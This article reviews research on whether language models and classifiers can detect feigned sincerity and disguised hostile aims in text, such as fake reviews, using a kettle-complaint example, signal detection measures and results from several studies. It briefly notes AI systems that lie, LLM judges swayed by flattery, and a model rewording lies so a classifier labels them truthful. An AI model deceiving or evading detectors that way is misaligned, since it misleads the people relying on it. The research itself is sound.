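# Can language models recognize performed sincerity and disguised adversarial framing in text?

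## What performed sincerity is and how its detection is scored

Performed sincerity is a show of feeling, belief or candor that an author lacks but wants readers to take as real. It appears in fake reviews, propaganda, sales talk and fraud. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write such texts on request. Companies and researchers also use the models to decide which reviews to publish, which posts to remove and which answers from other AI systems to accept. How well the models recognize a feigned feeling or a hidden purpose is a question in deception detection, which both psychologists and computer scientists study.

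The difficulty shows in a short complaint, invented here, on a shopping site:

> I bought two kettles from this company, and both lids cracked. I wrote to support three times and got no reply. I'm honestly furious, and I'd hate for anyone else to waste their money here.

The complaint could have been written by an angry customer or by an employee of a rival kettle maker who has never touched the product. The three messages to support sound like a real grievance, but they would be easy to invent. A decent person might add the concern for other shoppers, but it is also what a competitor would most like shoppers to read. The wording doesn't make either author more likely. An order record would help, but it would leave some doubt because the rival may have bought two kettles in order to complain about them.

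Suppose the rival's employee did write it. The fury is then performed sincerity. The friendly warning to other shoppers is disguised adversarial framing, wording that presents a hostile or self-serving aim as neutral, helpful or innocent. If another shopper grows suspicious and the author replies, "I don't work for anyone in this business, I just want a kettle that lasts," the reply is a false-flag denial, in which an author denies a real aim, act or affiliation, often under a false identity.

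Performed sincerity and disguised adversarial framing often occur together, but either can occur alone. A trade association that publishes an "independent guide to kettle safety" in flat prose, steering buyers to its own members, uses disguised framing without performed sincerity. Someone who gushes over an unwanted birthday present performs sincerity with no hostile aim. The definition of performed sincerity requires that the writer wants readers to take the displayed feelings as real. This excludes novelists and actors, who show feelings that are not their own without wanting to fool anybody, and it excludes irony for the same reason.

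### Insincerity and falsehood

Most philosophers who define lying do not treat detecting insincerity as a kind of fact-checking. Under the traditional definition, which James Edwin Mahon sets out in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), a person lies by making a statement they believe is false to someone else, intending that person to believe it. A true statement can therefore be a lie if the speaker believes it is false.

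Mahon illustrates the gap between sincerity and truth with a story by Jean-Paul Sartre. Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, tries to mislead his interrogators about where his comrade is hiding by sending them to the cemetery. By bad luck, the comrade is there. Ibbieta's statement is true, but on the traditional definition he has lied. In the more familiar reverse case, a politician who announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, is sincere even if no weapons exist.

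Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, turned this idea into an experimental definition that counts a text as deceptive when it misrepresents what its author believes, whether or not it is factually true. "The Earth revolves around the Sun" is deceptive if the writer believes otherwise and wants to look well informed. (Language models scored near chance on texts collected under this definition.) The complaint about the kettles works the same way. If the company's lids do crack, the rival's planted complaint is accurate but still deceptive, while a sincere customer may wrongly blame the manufacturer for damage the courier did. Checking the claim about the lids therefore doesn't help a model determine which of them wrote the complaint.

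Deception is also broader than lying, and much disguised framing deceives without lying. Mahon points out that a person can deceive without stating anything, by asking a question, faking an accent, or posting a smiley under news that makes them unhappy. A person can also deceive by saying only true things. In one example Mahon cites, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary truthfully answers that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, but leaves out that they had a date the night before. Philosophers call this a palter. Every sentence in a palter can pass a fact-check and match what its author believes, because the falsehood is in the impression the sentences leave.

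Two details of the definitions matter for labeling texts. First, a writer has deceived a reader only if the reader falls for it, but a lie is still a lie when the listener disbelieves it. Labels have to treat performed sincerity like lying, since a planted complaint is a plant whether or not it fools anyone. Second, an author may have no opinion either way. Mahon discusses a man who knows nothing about a bridge and persuades a woman that it is safe. Some philosophers hold that he deceives her if the bridge turns out to be dangerous, and they revise the definition so that the deceiver need only lack belief in the claim, rather than believe it is false. People paid to praise a hotel they have never visited are in much the same position, because they have no view of the hotel but write as if they did. The definition of performed sincerity used here covers them, because it requires only that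 the author not hold the belief the text expresses.

### Ground truth and the human baseline

To score how well a person or model judges honesty, researchers need to know independently whether each text is honest. This ground truth is hard to establish because honesty depends on what the author believed and intended. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of research on automated lie detection in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, and graded how each report had established ground truth. Only 36 used tasks in which the researchers could verify the statements themselves, for instance by asking people to describe a video that the researchers had also seen. In another 110, researchers told participants to lie or tell the truth and trusted them to comply. In 75, researchers inferred whether the statements were honest, sometimes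 from a plausible source such as a court's decision and sometimes from little more than human readers' impressions.

Human readers are a poor source for such labels. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or special aids. They were correct 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Among the 292 groups with a percentage score, accuracy ranged from 31% to 73%. Most of these people watched recordings with sound, but in experiments that compared media, those who read transcripts did not do significantly worse, so 54% is a fair baseline for text. The review excluded judgments of emotion, including emotions that people were trying to conceal, so this baseline applies better to false claims than to feigned anger.

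The average also combines two quite different numbers. People correctly accepted 61.3% of the honest messages and caught 47.6% of the lies. Their false-positive rate (the share of honest texts wrongly flagged) was therefore 38.7%, and their false-negative rate (the share of deceptive texts missed) was 52.4%. The imbalance comes from truth bias, a tendency to call texts honest whether or not they are. Lie bias is the opposite tendency. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine measures truth bias as the share of all messages that a judge calls honest, which was about 57% in Bond and DePaulo's data.

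### Discrimination and bias

A judge who grows more suspicious will catch more lies and also accuse more honest people. Nothing about the judge's skill has changed. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates the two. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, applies it to language models and describes two quantities: sensitivity, the ability to tell the two classes apart, and the criterion, the tendency to give one answer rather than the other. Sensitivity is what the word discrimination means in these pages. Its usual measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is

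d′ = z(share of deceptive texts flagged) − z(share of honest texts flagged),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A judge who flags honest and deceptive texts at the same rate has a d′ of zero, however high or low that rate is. A judge who gets 84% of each class right has a d′ of about 2. Putting the human averages into the formula gives −0.06 − (−0.29), or 0.23, close to the mean of 0.24 that Bond and DePaulo calculated study by study. People do discriminate, barely.

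Bond and DePaulo found that the studies they analyzed differed mainly in how suspicious participants were. Where participants caught more of the lies, they tended to judge fewer of the truths correctly (a correlation of −0.53). The share of messages that participants called honest was unrelated to the share they judged correctly.

Language models show the same pattern more strongly. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, had four models judge 700 statements under the guidance of seven theories of deception. Accuracy varied little between theories, from 50.9% to 58.8%, but the share of statements that the models called truthful ranged from 32.2% to 88.1%. They conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for deciding when they had little evidence, but no better information about the statement. A test that used only one theory and only lies could therefore have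 made the models look very good or very bad at detecting deception.

Bias can also hide a real ability to discriminate. In a pilot study, Laubrock asked four commercial models whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI, a question with a certain answer for the AI messages. None of the models labeled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI. Yet when Laubrock ranked the messages by the confidence of the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, a randomly chosen AI message ranked as more AI-like than a randomly chosen human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. The model could partly distinguish the two kinds of message, but its threshold for answering "AI" was too high. For the smallest model, the same figure was 20% to 34%, well below the 50% expected by chance. A bias towards "human" cannot explain this, because it shifts every message equally and doesn't change their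 order, so the smallest model must have tended to rank human messages as more AI-like than AI ones.

### Why a percentage can mislead

A judge's accuracy can change with the mix of honest and deceptive texts even when its error rates stay the same. For example, a judge that labels 90% of texts honest at random can't tell the two apart. On 100 texts, half of them deceptive, it accepts on average 45 of the 50 honest texts and flags 5 of the 50 deceptive ones, so its accuracy is 50%. On 100 texts of which 90 are honest, it accepts 81 of the honest texts and flags one of the ten deceptive ones, so its accuracy is 82%. In both cases it wrongly flags 10% of honest texts and misses 90% of deceptive ones.

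The arithmetic follows a formula that Levine developed with Hee Sun Park, in which overall accuracy is the accuracy on truths times the share of truths, plus the accuracy on lies times the share of lies. The same formula gives the overall accuracy that Bond and DePaulo's human judges would have if the share of lies changed but their error rates did not.

| Judge | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Score, half the texts honest | Score, 90% honest |
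|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls 90% honest at random | 10% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Calls everything honest | 0% | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Average person in Bond and DePaulo | 38.7% | 52.4% | 54% | 60% |

On the mostly honest set, the only judge in the table with any ability to tell honest messages from deceptive ones comes last. The effect also appears in experiments. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the share of honest messages in three experiments, and accuracy rose linearly with it each time. Trained systems can also score worse than a judge with no discrimination. Loconte and colleagues estimate that when 90% of the texts belong to one class, the average published model scores 83.6%, less than the 90% it would score by always naming that class.

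An accuracy figure therefore means little without the prevalence, the share of deceptive texts among all those judged. Prevalence was 50% in 343 of the 384 groups that Bond and DePaulo analyzed, but few review sites or inboxes have that share. Where deception is rare, even a modest false-positive rate can make false alarms outnumber correct detections.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Loconte and colleagues describe a trade-off throughout the field. In experiments, researchers can be more certain who lied, but the lies are artificial. Real-life texts contain deception that people chose for themselves, but researchers often have to guess which texts are deceptive.

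Lies that participants write on instruction are good for measuring discrimination and bias, since each text has a known author and a known assignment. They are weaker evidence about lies with money or reputation at stake, and their labels are imperfect because people build lies out of true memories and include false details in honest accounts. A trained classifier, a model fitted to labeled examples of honest and deceptive text, can show that two collections differ. Researchers have to test it on texts from elsewhere to get a clearer idea of whether the difference is deception or an accident of how they gathered each collection. A prompted model, a general language model that answers in words without such training, has had less chance to learn those accidents, but its failure does not prove that the text holds no signal. In Laubrock's main experiments, simple classifiers applied to the models'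 internal states separated human from AI texts well, while the models' own answers did not.

Rewriting a text tests how easily an author can remove the features a detector relies on. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model could reword deceptive statements so that a classifier labeled them truthful. This kind of result shows a weakness in one detector, and a detector that relies on different features might still identify the reworded statements as deceptive.

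Fake reviews are closer to the kettle complaint. In the best-known collection, which Laubrock also used, hotel guests wrote 800 reviews and crowd workers who had never stayed at the hotels wrote the other 800. We know which reviews are fake, but the two groups differ in motive and occasion as well as honesty, and a detector may pick up on any of these differences. Social media posts are even more realistic, but researchers usually can't ask the people who wrote them whether they were sincere, so the labels often come from readers. A model that agrees with those labels has matched readers' impressions of insincerity, which is far from matching the facts because people score poorly at detecting it.

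Other experiments test LLM judges, which are language models that score, rank or classify texts for some other purpose, such as grading answers. Researchers can add flattery or a confident tone to an answer, leave its substance alone, and see whether the grade rises. This measures whether rhetoric sways the judge, which is separate from both discrimination and bias, because a model might identify the flattery if asked and still give the higher mark. Researchers can also plant a hidden aim in a text or a system. They then know the correct label for certain and can make the aim as rare as they like, but they can only plant aims they have thought of. When an AI system lies, researchers can examine the author unusually closely by inspecting its instructions and internal states. Whether they label a statement a lie then depends on what they accept as the system's belief.

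Questioning the author or checking records adds evidence that the original text didn't contain, and may catch far more deception than reading alone. But if a request for an order number exposes the kettle reviewer, the evidence came from the order records, and the three-sentence complaint is as ambiguous as before.

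## Language models asked to tell lies from honest statements

The most direct way to test whether a language model can judge honesty is to prompt it with statements that researchers know to be honest or deceptive and ask whether each speaker was lying. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 such studies with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The studies used audio and video recordings, so their results apply to text only indirectly, although experiments with transcripts have found a similar pattern.

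Gemini was most accurate, at 57.7%, on recordings of people describing their feelings about friends. These recordings are especially relevant because a person who professes affection they don't feel is performing sincerity. Gemini labeled 71.7% of the speakers honest. If half of them were lying, it correctly labeled about 79% of the honest speakers and about 36% of the liars.

The bias reversed when the recordings came from interrogations about cheating in a game, and Gemini called more than three-quarters of the people liars. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, a Michigan State University news report (Higley, 2025), describes one study in which Gemini correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. Those rates give a d′ of 0.21, almost the same as the 0.23 for people in Bond and DePaulo's review. Gemini could tell liars from honest people about as well as the average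 person can, but it tended to disbelieve speakers, while people tend to believe them.

An earlier version of the paper calls this a "guilt bias" in denials of wrongdoing. Cheaters and innocent people use much the same words to deny cheating, so a judge that treats the denial as a sign of guilt will catch most of the cheaters and wrongly flag most of the others. Markowitz and Levine also told Gemini to answer as an FBI agent or as an undergraduate, among other personas. In a later summary, they reported that the personas made no meaningful difference to accuracy or bias.

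### How a lie bias leads to 15.9% accuracy

Gemini was 42.7% accurate on the longer interviews, according to Cohen's news article about the research, *Can AI detect when a person is lying*. People judge interviews of this kind correctly more than 70% of the time. Gemini's lowest score, 15.9%, came from a version of these interviews in which most speakers were telling the truth, as in ordinary life.

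The score could fall that far without any change in the model's behavior. A judge that flags 80% of liars but also 95% of honest speakers is right about only 5% of the honest speakers. It would score 42.5% on an even mix of the two groups. If only one speaker in seven were lying, the 5% would count six times as much as the 80%, and the score would drop to 15.7%. These error rates and the one-in-seven mix are invented, but the resulting scores are close to both of Gemini's.

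Gemini's real error rates on these interviews must have been nearly as lopsided. It scored 15.9% overall, so if it did better on lies than on truths, as it did in the short interrogations, it must have judged fewer than 16% of the honest speakers truthful.

Bias doesn't explain the 42.7% score, though. If the first set of interviews was evenly mixed, a score below 50% means Gemini flagged honest people slightly more often than liars. Something in the longer interviews misled it, while people did unusually well on them.

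Earlier models had the opposite bias, toward judging messages honest. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) compared people with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. People called 59% to 64% of messages honest, depending on how researchers asked the question, while the models called 67% to 99% honest. GPT-4 raised no suspicion of deception when nobody asked it about honesty. This matters for everyday use because a shopper who asks a chatbot to summarize complaints about a kettle hasn't asked whether any of them are fake.

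The wording of the question strongly affected these early models' answers. According to error rates reprinted in *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025), the models caught about 1% of the lies when asked a neutral question. When the prompt stated that half of the messages were lies, they caught 45%, but they also wrongly flagged 22% of the honest messages, up from 0.25%. Most of the apparent improvement came from the models answering "lie" more readily.

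### Trials, friends and hotel reviews

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested three prompted models on transcripts of 121 clips from real trials, transcripts of 320 recordings in which people described someone they liked or disliked, and 1,600 hotel reviews. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and two much smaller ones, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. In the zero-shot condition, a model received only the instructions and the text. In the few-shot condition, it also received up to ten labeled examples from the same collection. The researchers chose these examples either at random or for their similarity to the text. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the three on trials and reviews.

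| GPT-4o's accuracy on | No examples | Random examples | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial transcripts | 67.6% | 71.7% | 79.6% |
| Descriptions of people | 52.4% | 53.2% | 55.7% |
| Hotel reviews | 58.5% | 68.4% | 74.5% |

The scores with examples are slightly inflated because Miah and colleagues tried five different numbers of examples and reported the best result, but the pattern is still clear. Without examples, GPT-4o was slightly above chance on reviews and barely above it on descriptions of people, while Llama scored between 49.6% and 54.7% on all three collections. Examples helped a lot with reviews and trials but hardly at all with the descriptions, where no model scored above 57.0%.

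The way the researchers found similar examples partly explains the results for the reviews. For a fake review, about seven of the ten most similar reviews were also fake, so a model could do well by repeating the most common label among its examples. Miah and colleagues also acknowledge that the models may have learned to tell crowd workers from hotel guests. The descriptions of people gave the models less help of this kind, because the same participants both lied and told the truth, and a text's nearest neighbors were about evenly split between honest and deceptive.

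Miah and colleagues also asked the models to justify their verdicts, and counted the cues the models cited. The most common was specific detail, which the models took as a sign of honesty. In a sample of 86 reviews where Llama cited detail or the lack of it, it called all 67 reviews that lacked detail deceptive, including 13 that were genuine, and called the other 19 honest, including seven that were fake. The cue worked moderately well for reviews, but vagueness was a poor cue for descriptions of people. Llama cited it 16 times, called the speaker deceptive every time, and was wrong in 11 cases. In one of these, the speaker said that a group had stopped seeing a peer "just because the, that whole reason," which is how people who are upset often talk.

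The models tended to treat strong emotion as a sign of truth, so one accepted a deceptive statement in which the speaker exaggerated their feelings to seem credible. Yet the models also often labeled real admiration and affection as deceptive. Both errors matter for detecting performed sincerity, because a writer can easily overstate a faked feeling, and a sincere writer may also be effusive.

These explanations are weak evidence of how the models reached their verdicts, because each model gave its verdict before its reasons. When the models gave their reasons first, so that the reasoning could influence the verdict, accuracy mostly fell. On the trial transcripts, it dropped from 65.7% to 58.1% for Llama and from 68.2% to 58.7% for Gemma.

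### What a trial verdict is worth as a label

GPT-4o's 79.6% on trials is the study's highest score for a prompted model, but the trial labels are the least reliable. The people who built the trial collection labeled clips by case outcome, counting a speaker as lying if the verdict was guilty and as truthful if the case ended in acquittal or a later exoneration.

A verdict settles whether the prosecution proved its charge, not whether the few sentences in a clip are true. Guilty defendants say many true things on the stand, and courts sometimes convict innocent people or acquit guilty ones. Jurors who hear a defendant testify also decide partly on whether they believe the testimony, so the label contains a human judgment of credibility. A model that agrees with the verdict may have learned what makes a speaker convincing to jurors.

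The transcripts may also reveal the outcome. They come from public cases, so a large model's training data could have included reports about some of them. A person who speaks after an exoneration may mention it. Miah and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

Unreliable labels normally make a detector look worse. Loconte and colleagues found that accuracy was about five points lower when labels were inferred from plausible sources, such as court decisions, than when researchers could verify them. So GPT-4o's high score of 79.6% suggests that something in the transcripts correlates with the verdicts. That might be honesty, or it might be how convicted and acquitted people talk about their situations. The sample is also small, at 121 clips, so the margin of error on that score is about seven points either way. Without examples, the same model scored 67.6%.

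### Seven theories of how lies differ from truths

Prompted models may do poorly because nobody has told them what to look for. In 2026, Markowitz and Levine gave models the leading theories of deception and measured whether this helped. The theories disagree about where the signs of a lie are.

Two theories of deception depend mostly on what an observer can see or hear, little of which is preserved in a transcript. In Paul Ekman's leakage approach, liars in high-stakes situations unintentionally reveal their real emotions through brief facial expressions and signs of mental effort. The four-factor theory adds arousal and attempts to control one's behavior. Researchers have largely abandoned it since a 2003 review found that most cues to deception are faint and unreliable.

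Information manipulation theory holds that people deceive by secretly breaking the ordinary rules of conversation, which require a speaker to be truthful, clear and relevant and to give enough information. It predicts that the most common method is leaving something out, as Mary did when she told John that Valentino had been ill. Interpersonal deception theory treats lying as an exchange in which liars adjust to the reactions they get, so the theory should work best when a judge can read both sides of an interview.

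Two other approaches look for differences in content. The verifiability approach assumes that honest people want others to confirm their account, so they give details that someone could check, such as a named witness or a card payment. It assumes that liars want to sound just as informative but avoid details that could expose them. The judge only has to notice whether the details could be checked, without checking them. The details and complications approach predicts that honest accounts contain more detail and more minor problems that make the story more complicated than it needs to be.

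According to Levine's truth-default theory, most communication is honest, and people believe what they hear unless something triggers suspicion. In *When to believe lies*, an essay for the website IAI, Levine gives the example of readers who don't wonder whether Levine really wrote the book *Duped* until the essay raises the question, and who mostly still believe it afterwards. The theory has little to do with the wording of lies, but it predicts that judges will do better on truths than on lies. It also predicts that people catch lies mainly through outside evidence and confessions, and the experiment offered neither.

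### What the theories changed

Markowitz and Levine built a retrieval system for each theory. They asked the theorists for up to ten of their most important works, and chose the works themselves when a theorist declined or didn't reply. Software split the resulting 50 sources into 5,808 passages. For each statement, it searched one theory's passages by shared keywords and by similarity of meaning, then merged the two rankings. The top six passages went into the prompt before the statement, and the model had to answer "truthful" or "deceptive" and cite the passages it used. Levine took no part in building the systems or analyzing the results, because one of the theories was Levine's.

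The 700 statements came from five published collections: hotel reviews, descriptions of people, trial transcripts, and two sets of interviews in which students denied cheating in a trivia game. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each judged every statement under every theory, once with the retrieved passages and once without, for a total of 39,200 judgments.

Accuracy was 54.5% with the passages and 54.6% without them. The passages only slightly reduced the share of statements the models called honest, from 59.7% to 57.0%. That share varied far more with the choice of theory, ranging from 32.2% with the verifiability approach to 88.1% with truth-default theory.

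The most accurate of the seven theories, details and complications, reached 58.8%. Calling every statement honest would have scored 59.4%, because 416 of the 700 statements were honest. The uneven mix also favored theories that lean towards belief. In the first set of cheating interviews, 94 of the 112 students were telling the truth. Truth-default theory scored about 74% there and interpersonal deception theory about 30%, and nearly all of the gap comes from how readily the models answered "truthful." Markowitz and Levine point out that interpersonal deception theory did better, at about 43%, on the second set, which included the interviewer's questions. The theory's emphasis on interaction could explain the improvement, but the second set contained only five liars, and the models called more of the students honest.

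The reviews and the descriptions of people contain an even mix of lies and honest statements, so they allow a fairer comparison. d′, calculated from the study's error rates on these two collections, measures how well the models distinguish lies from honest statements, separately from any bias toward one answer. The figures below are for prompts without retrieved passages and combine all four models.

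| Theory in the prompt | Reviews called honest | d′ on reviews | Descriptions called honest | d′ on descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details and complications | 50.4% | 1.1 | 40.5% | 0.1 |
| Verifiability approach | 57.1% | 1.2 | 17.6% | 0.2 |
| Four-factor theory | 82.8% | 0.9 | 73.0% | 0.1 |
| Leakage approach | 83.0% | 1.2 | 66.1% | 0.2 |
| Interpersonal deception theory | 91.6% | 1.3 | 69.4% | 0.1 |
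| Information manipulation theory | 92.4% | 1.2 | 76.8% | 0.1 |
| Truth-default theory | 98.1% | 1.0 | 91.1% | 0.1 |

Discrimination depends on the material and hardly at all on the theory. It is moderate for reviews and close to zero for descriptions of people. The d′ values at the bottom of the table are rough, because under truth-default theory the models flagged only one honest review as deceptive in 400 judgments. Even so, the table supports Markowitz and Levine's interpretation that the theories gave the models a decision rule but no better evidence.

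Bias can also greatly distort an accuracy score. On reviews, accuracy ran from 51.6% under truth-default theory to 71.9% under the verifiability approach, though models told honest reviews from fake ones about equally well with either prompt. The gap is therefore not evidence that looking for checkable details makes a model far better at spotting fake reviews. On descriptions of people, the same instruction made the models call more than 80% of speakers liars, with an accuracy of 52.4%. Few people mention a witness or a receipt when they explain why they like someone, so a rule that treats missing details as suspicious labels most of them liars.

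Even the prompts without retrieved passages stated the theory's main principles, so the study never tested the models without the theory. The near-identical scores of 54.5% and 54.6% show that adding six passages of scholarship to a summary of the theory made no difference, but not how the models would have done with a plain question.

Any theory could also have added only a limited amount, because the cues are weak even when people apply them carefully. Loconte and colleagues convert earlier findings on the verifiability approach into an accuracy of 59.7%. Their pooled figure for trained classifiers, which can combine many cues, is 74.4%.

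### Whether newer models do better

These results might not hold for newer or larger models. Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o both date from 2024, and language models have improved considerably since then. If deception leaves subtle traces in text, a more capable model might find them.

Barkett and colleagues tested part of this idea in 2025 by comparing ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. They gave eight models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, and asked about each review in three ways. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Across the three main pairs of reasoning and ordinary models, the reasoning models called 59% of reviews honest on average, compared with 71% for the ordinary ones. The highest accuracy was 74.5%, from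 the reasoning model o3 when the prompt mentioned that the text might be deceptive. GPT-4.1 scored 55.0% on the same prompt.

The error rates suggest that o3's large gain in accuracy came from calling many more reviews fake, which helped because the test had an even mix of fake and genuine reviews. Across the three prompts, GPT-4.1 caught 16% of the fake reviews and wrongly flagged 2% of the genuine ones, for a d′ of about 1.1. o3 caught 65% and wrongly flagged 26%, for a d′ of about 1.0. GPT-4.1's d′ is based on only six false alarms and could easily be off by a few tenths, but there is no sign that reasoning made o3 better at telling the two kinds of review apart.

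The other models don't consistently do better if they are newer or use reasoning. R1, a reasoning model, called more reviews honest than the non-reasoning V3 did. The reasoning model o4-mini, which came out alongside o3, caught only 7% of the fakes with a neutral prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 66.5% of the reviews honest when the question was neutral and 29.0% when it mentioned possible deception, and its accuracy fell from 69.5% to 59.5%. Changing one sentence in the prompt affected its results more than switching between many pairs of models would have.

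In the 2026 study by Markowitz and Levine, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was significantly more accurate than GPT-4o, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which seems to support the objection. But it was also significantly more inclined to call statements honest. Since 59% of the statements were honest, this bias would have raised its accuracy even if it were no better than the others at telling lies from honest statements. Its lead may reflect real ability, bias, or both, and comparing the models' d′ would help settle this. GPT-4o and Llama 3 did not differ significantly in either accuracy or bias.

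Tests on old public collections are also less reliable because a model may have seen the texts in training, perhaps with their labels. The hotel reviews, for example, have been available since 2011. Barkett and colleagues think this had a negligible effect on their results, but they didn't measure it. A newer model that scored 90% on the same reviews would still need to be tested on unpublished statements.

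The best reason to expect more from current models is their performance on a related task. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a person or an AI wrote a text's prose, and which of the two supplied its ideas. GPT-4o got both answers right for 27% of the documents, GPT-5.2 for 59%, and the leading models of late 2026 for 91%. Claude Fable 5.2 was right about the prose 94% of the time and about the ideas 97% of the time. GPT-4o's failures to tell lies from honest statements are therefore poor evidence of how well the late-2026 models could do, and none of the experiments described above included a model of that generation.

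However, it may be much easier to tell whether an AI or a person wrote a text than whether the writer is honest. AI systems and people have different writing habits, which can show in almost any paragraph. Someone truthfully describing a friend and someone pretending to like an enemy may have the same habits, and the liar can borrow every detail from a friend they really do like. On those descriptions, every prompted model stayed near chance, even when given labeled examples or seven theories.

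## Trained classifiers and whether text carries the signal

A trained classifier, unlike a prompted model, learns from hundreds or thousands of labeled statements, so it can pick up patterns too faint for readers to notice or not predicted by any theory of deception. If honest and deceptive texts differ in wording at all, a classifier has a good chance of finding the difference.

To build a classifier, researchers first collect statements and label each one honest or deceptive. Software then turns each statement into a list of numbers. The oldest method counts the words in each of several categories, often with a dictionary program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). The complaint about the kettles has 35 words, four first-person pronouns and two words for negative emotion ("furious" and "hate"), so a list of just these three counts would be (35, 4, 2). Other methods count every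 word separately or use an embedding, a long list of numbers that a neural network produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

The third step is training. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the computer searches for the weights that best reproduce the labels in this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃))

Here p is the estimated probability that a statement is deceptive, the x's are its features, the w's are their weights, and b sets the starting point. If liars in the training set wrote "I" less often than honest people did, the weight for first-person pronouns will tend to be negative, in which case each additional "I" lowers p. Researchers can also fine-tune a language model by taking one already trained on a large body of text and training it further on labeled statements. The trained classifier then labels a new statement deceptive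 if p is above a threshold, usually 0.5.

A classifier gives the complaint about the kettles the same p whether an angry customer or the rival's employee wrote it. It can do better than chance on such complaints only if the two kinds of author tend to write differently.

### Accuracy across 25 years of studies

Loconte and colleagues found 6,136 classification models in the 289 reports they reviewed, and pooled the accuracy of 3,653 of them, tested on 97 datasets. The models averaged 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%) on an even mix of honest and deceptive statements, while people average 54%.

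Studies of individual cues usually report an effect size instead of an accuracy. Hedges' g, the most common one here, is the distance between the averages of two groups, measured in standard deviations. Suppose the honest and deceptive texts each form a bell curve on some feature, such as the number of details, and that the curves are equally wide, with peaks g apart. The best place to divide them is halfway, at a distance of g/2 from each peak. The share of texts on the correct side of the line is then

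accuracy = Φ(g/2),

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into the share of cases below it (the reverse of z in the formula for d′). An earlier meta-analysis of cues that computers can count found an average g of 0.26. Half of that is 0.13, and Φ(0.13) is 0.552, so a judge who relied on a typical cue would be right 55.2% of the time. The same formula run backwards shows that an accuracy of 74.4% requires a g of about 1.31, five times the separation that a typical cue provides.

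| Method | Separation (g) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One typical word-based cue | 0.26 | 55.2% |
| Checkable details | 0.49 | 59.7% |
| Several cues combined, in theory | 0.93 | 67.9% |
| People scoring statements with a checklist | 1.05 | 70% |
| Trained classifiers | 1.31 | 74.4% |

Many familiar cues are weaker than the typical cue. According to *Verbal Lie Detection*, a review of the field, studies have tested self-references, negative emotion words and variety of vocabulary at least 22 times each, and none was related to deception. The review reports that "exclusive" words such as "but" and "except" are more common in lies (g = 0.31). Velutharambath and colleagues summarize a theory that predicts they should be less common, because drawing distinctions takes effort that liars need for other things.

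Classifiers seem to do better than any single cue because they combine many cues, and newer technology has added little. In Loconte and colleagues' analysis, embeddings scored 1.5 percentage points higher than word categories and other simple features. Fine-tuned versions of earlier language models, such as Google's BERT, scored 3.5 points higher than simple statistical methods like logistic regression, while large language models scored 1.2 points lower than those methods.

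The result for large language models comes from only 12 reports, and researchers mostly prompted the models instead of training them. *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned Google's FLAN-T5 on opinions, memories and plans, and larger versions of the model did better. The meta-analysis also covers no research published after 2025, so it can't show how well the models of 2026 would do after training.

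Loconte and colleagues argue that automated methods have reached a ceiling of 70% to 75%. They point out that trained people with checklists score about 70%, and that interviews designed to make lying harder reach 71%. The ceiling is an average that has stopped rising, and some classifiers score well above 75% on particular collections. The average could also overestimate or underestimate how well text reveals deception.

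### What moves the average

The choice of data affected accuracy more than the choice of model. Classifiers scored 5.7 points higher on statements that participants had been told to make true or false, and that researchers couldn't check, than on verifiable statements. Only 12.46% of the reports used verifiable statements. Loconte and colleagues suggest that instructed lies may differ from truths more clearly than real-life lies do. A person who invents a whole hotel stay writes a very different text from someone who changes one detail of a real one, and 64% of the reports studied outright fabrication.

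Whether the experiment was online or in person mattered even more. Predicted accuracy was 80.5% for online experiments and 62.0% for in-person ones, although the in-person interval runs from 45% to 76%. Online studies are usually larger, which gives classifiers more examples to learn from. Computer scientists, who tend to aim for accurate predictions, also favor online studies, while psychologists have more often run small laboratory experiments to study causes.

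For labels that researchers inferred from weak evidence, such as readers' impressions, the analysis predicts an accuracy of 12.8%, which is 69.4 points lower than for verifiable labels. If classifiers really performed that badly, reversing their answers would make them right about 87% of the time. The figure means very little because nearly all the weakly labeled data came from natural online sources, such as posts and reviews. As Loconte and colleagues warn, the statistical model could therefore barely separate the effect of weak labels from the effect of the source.

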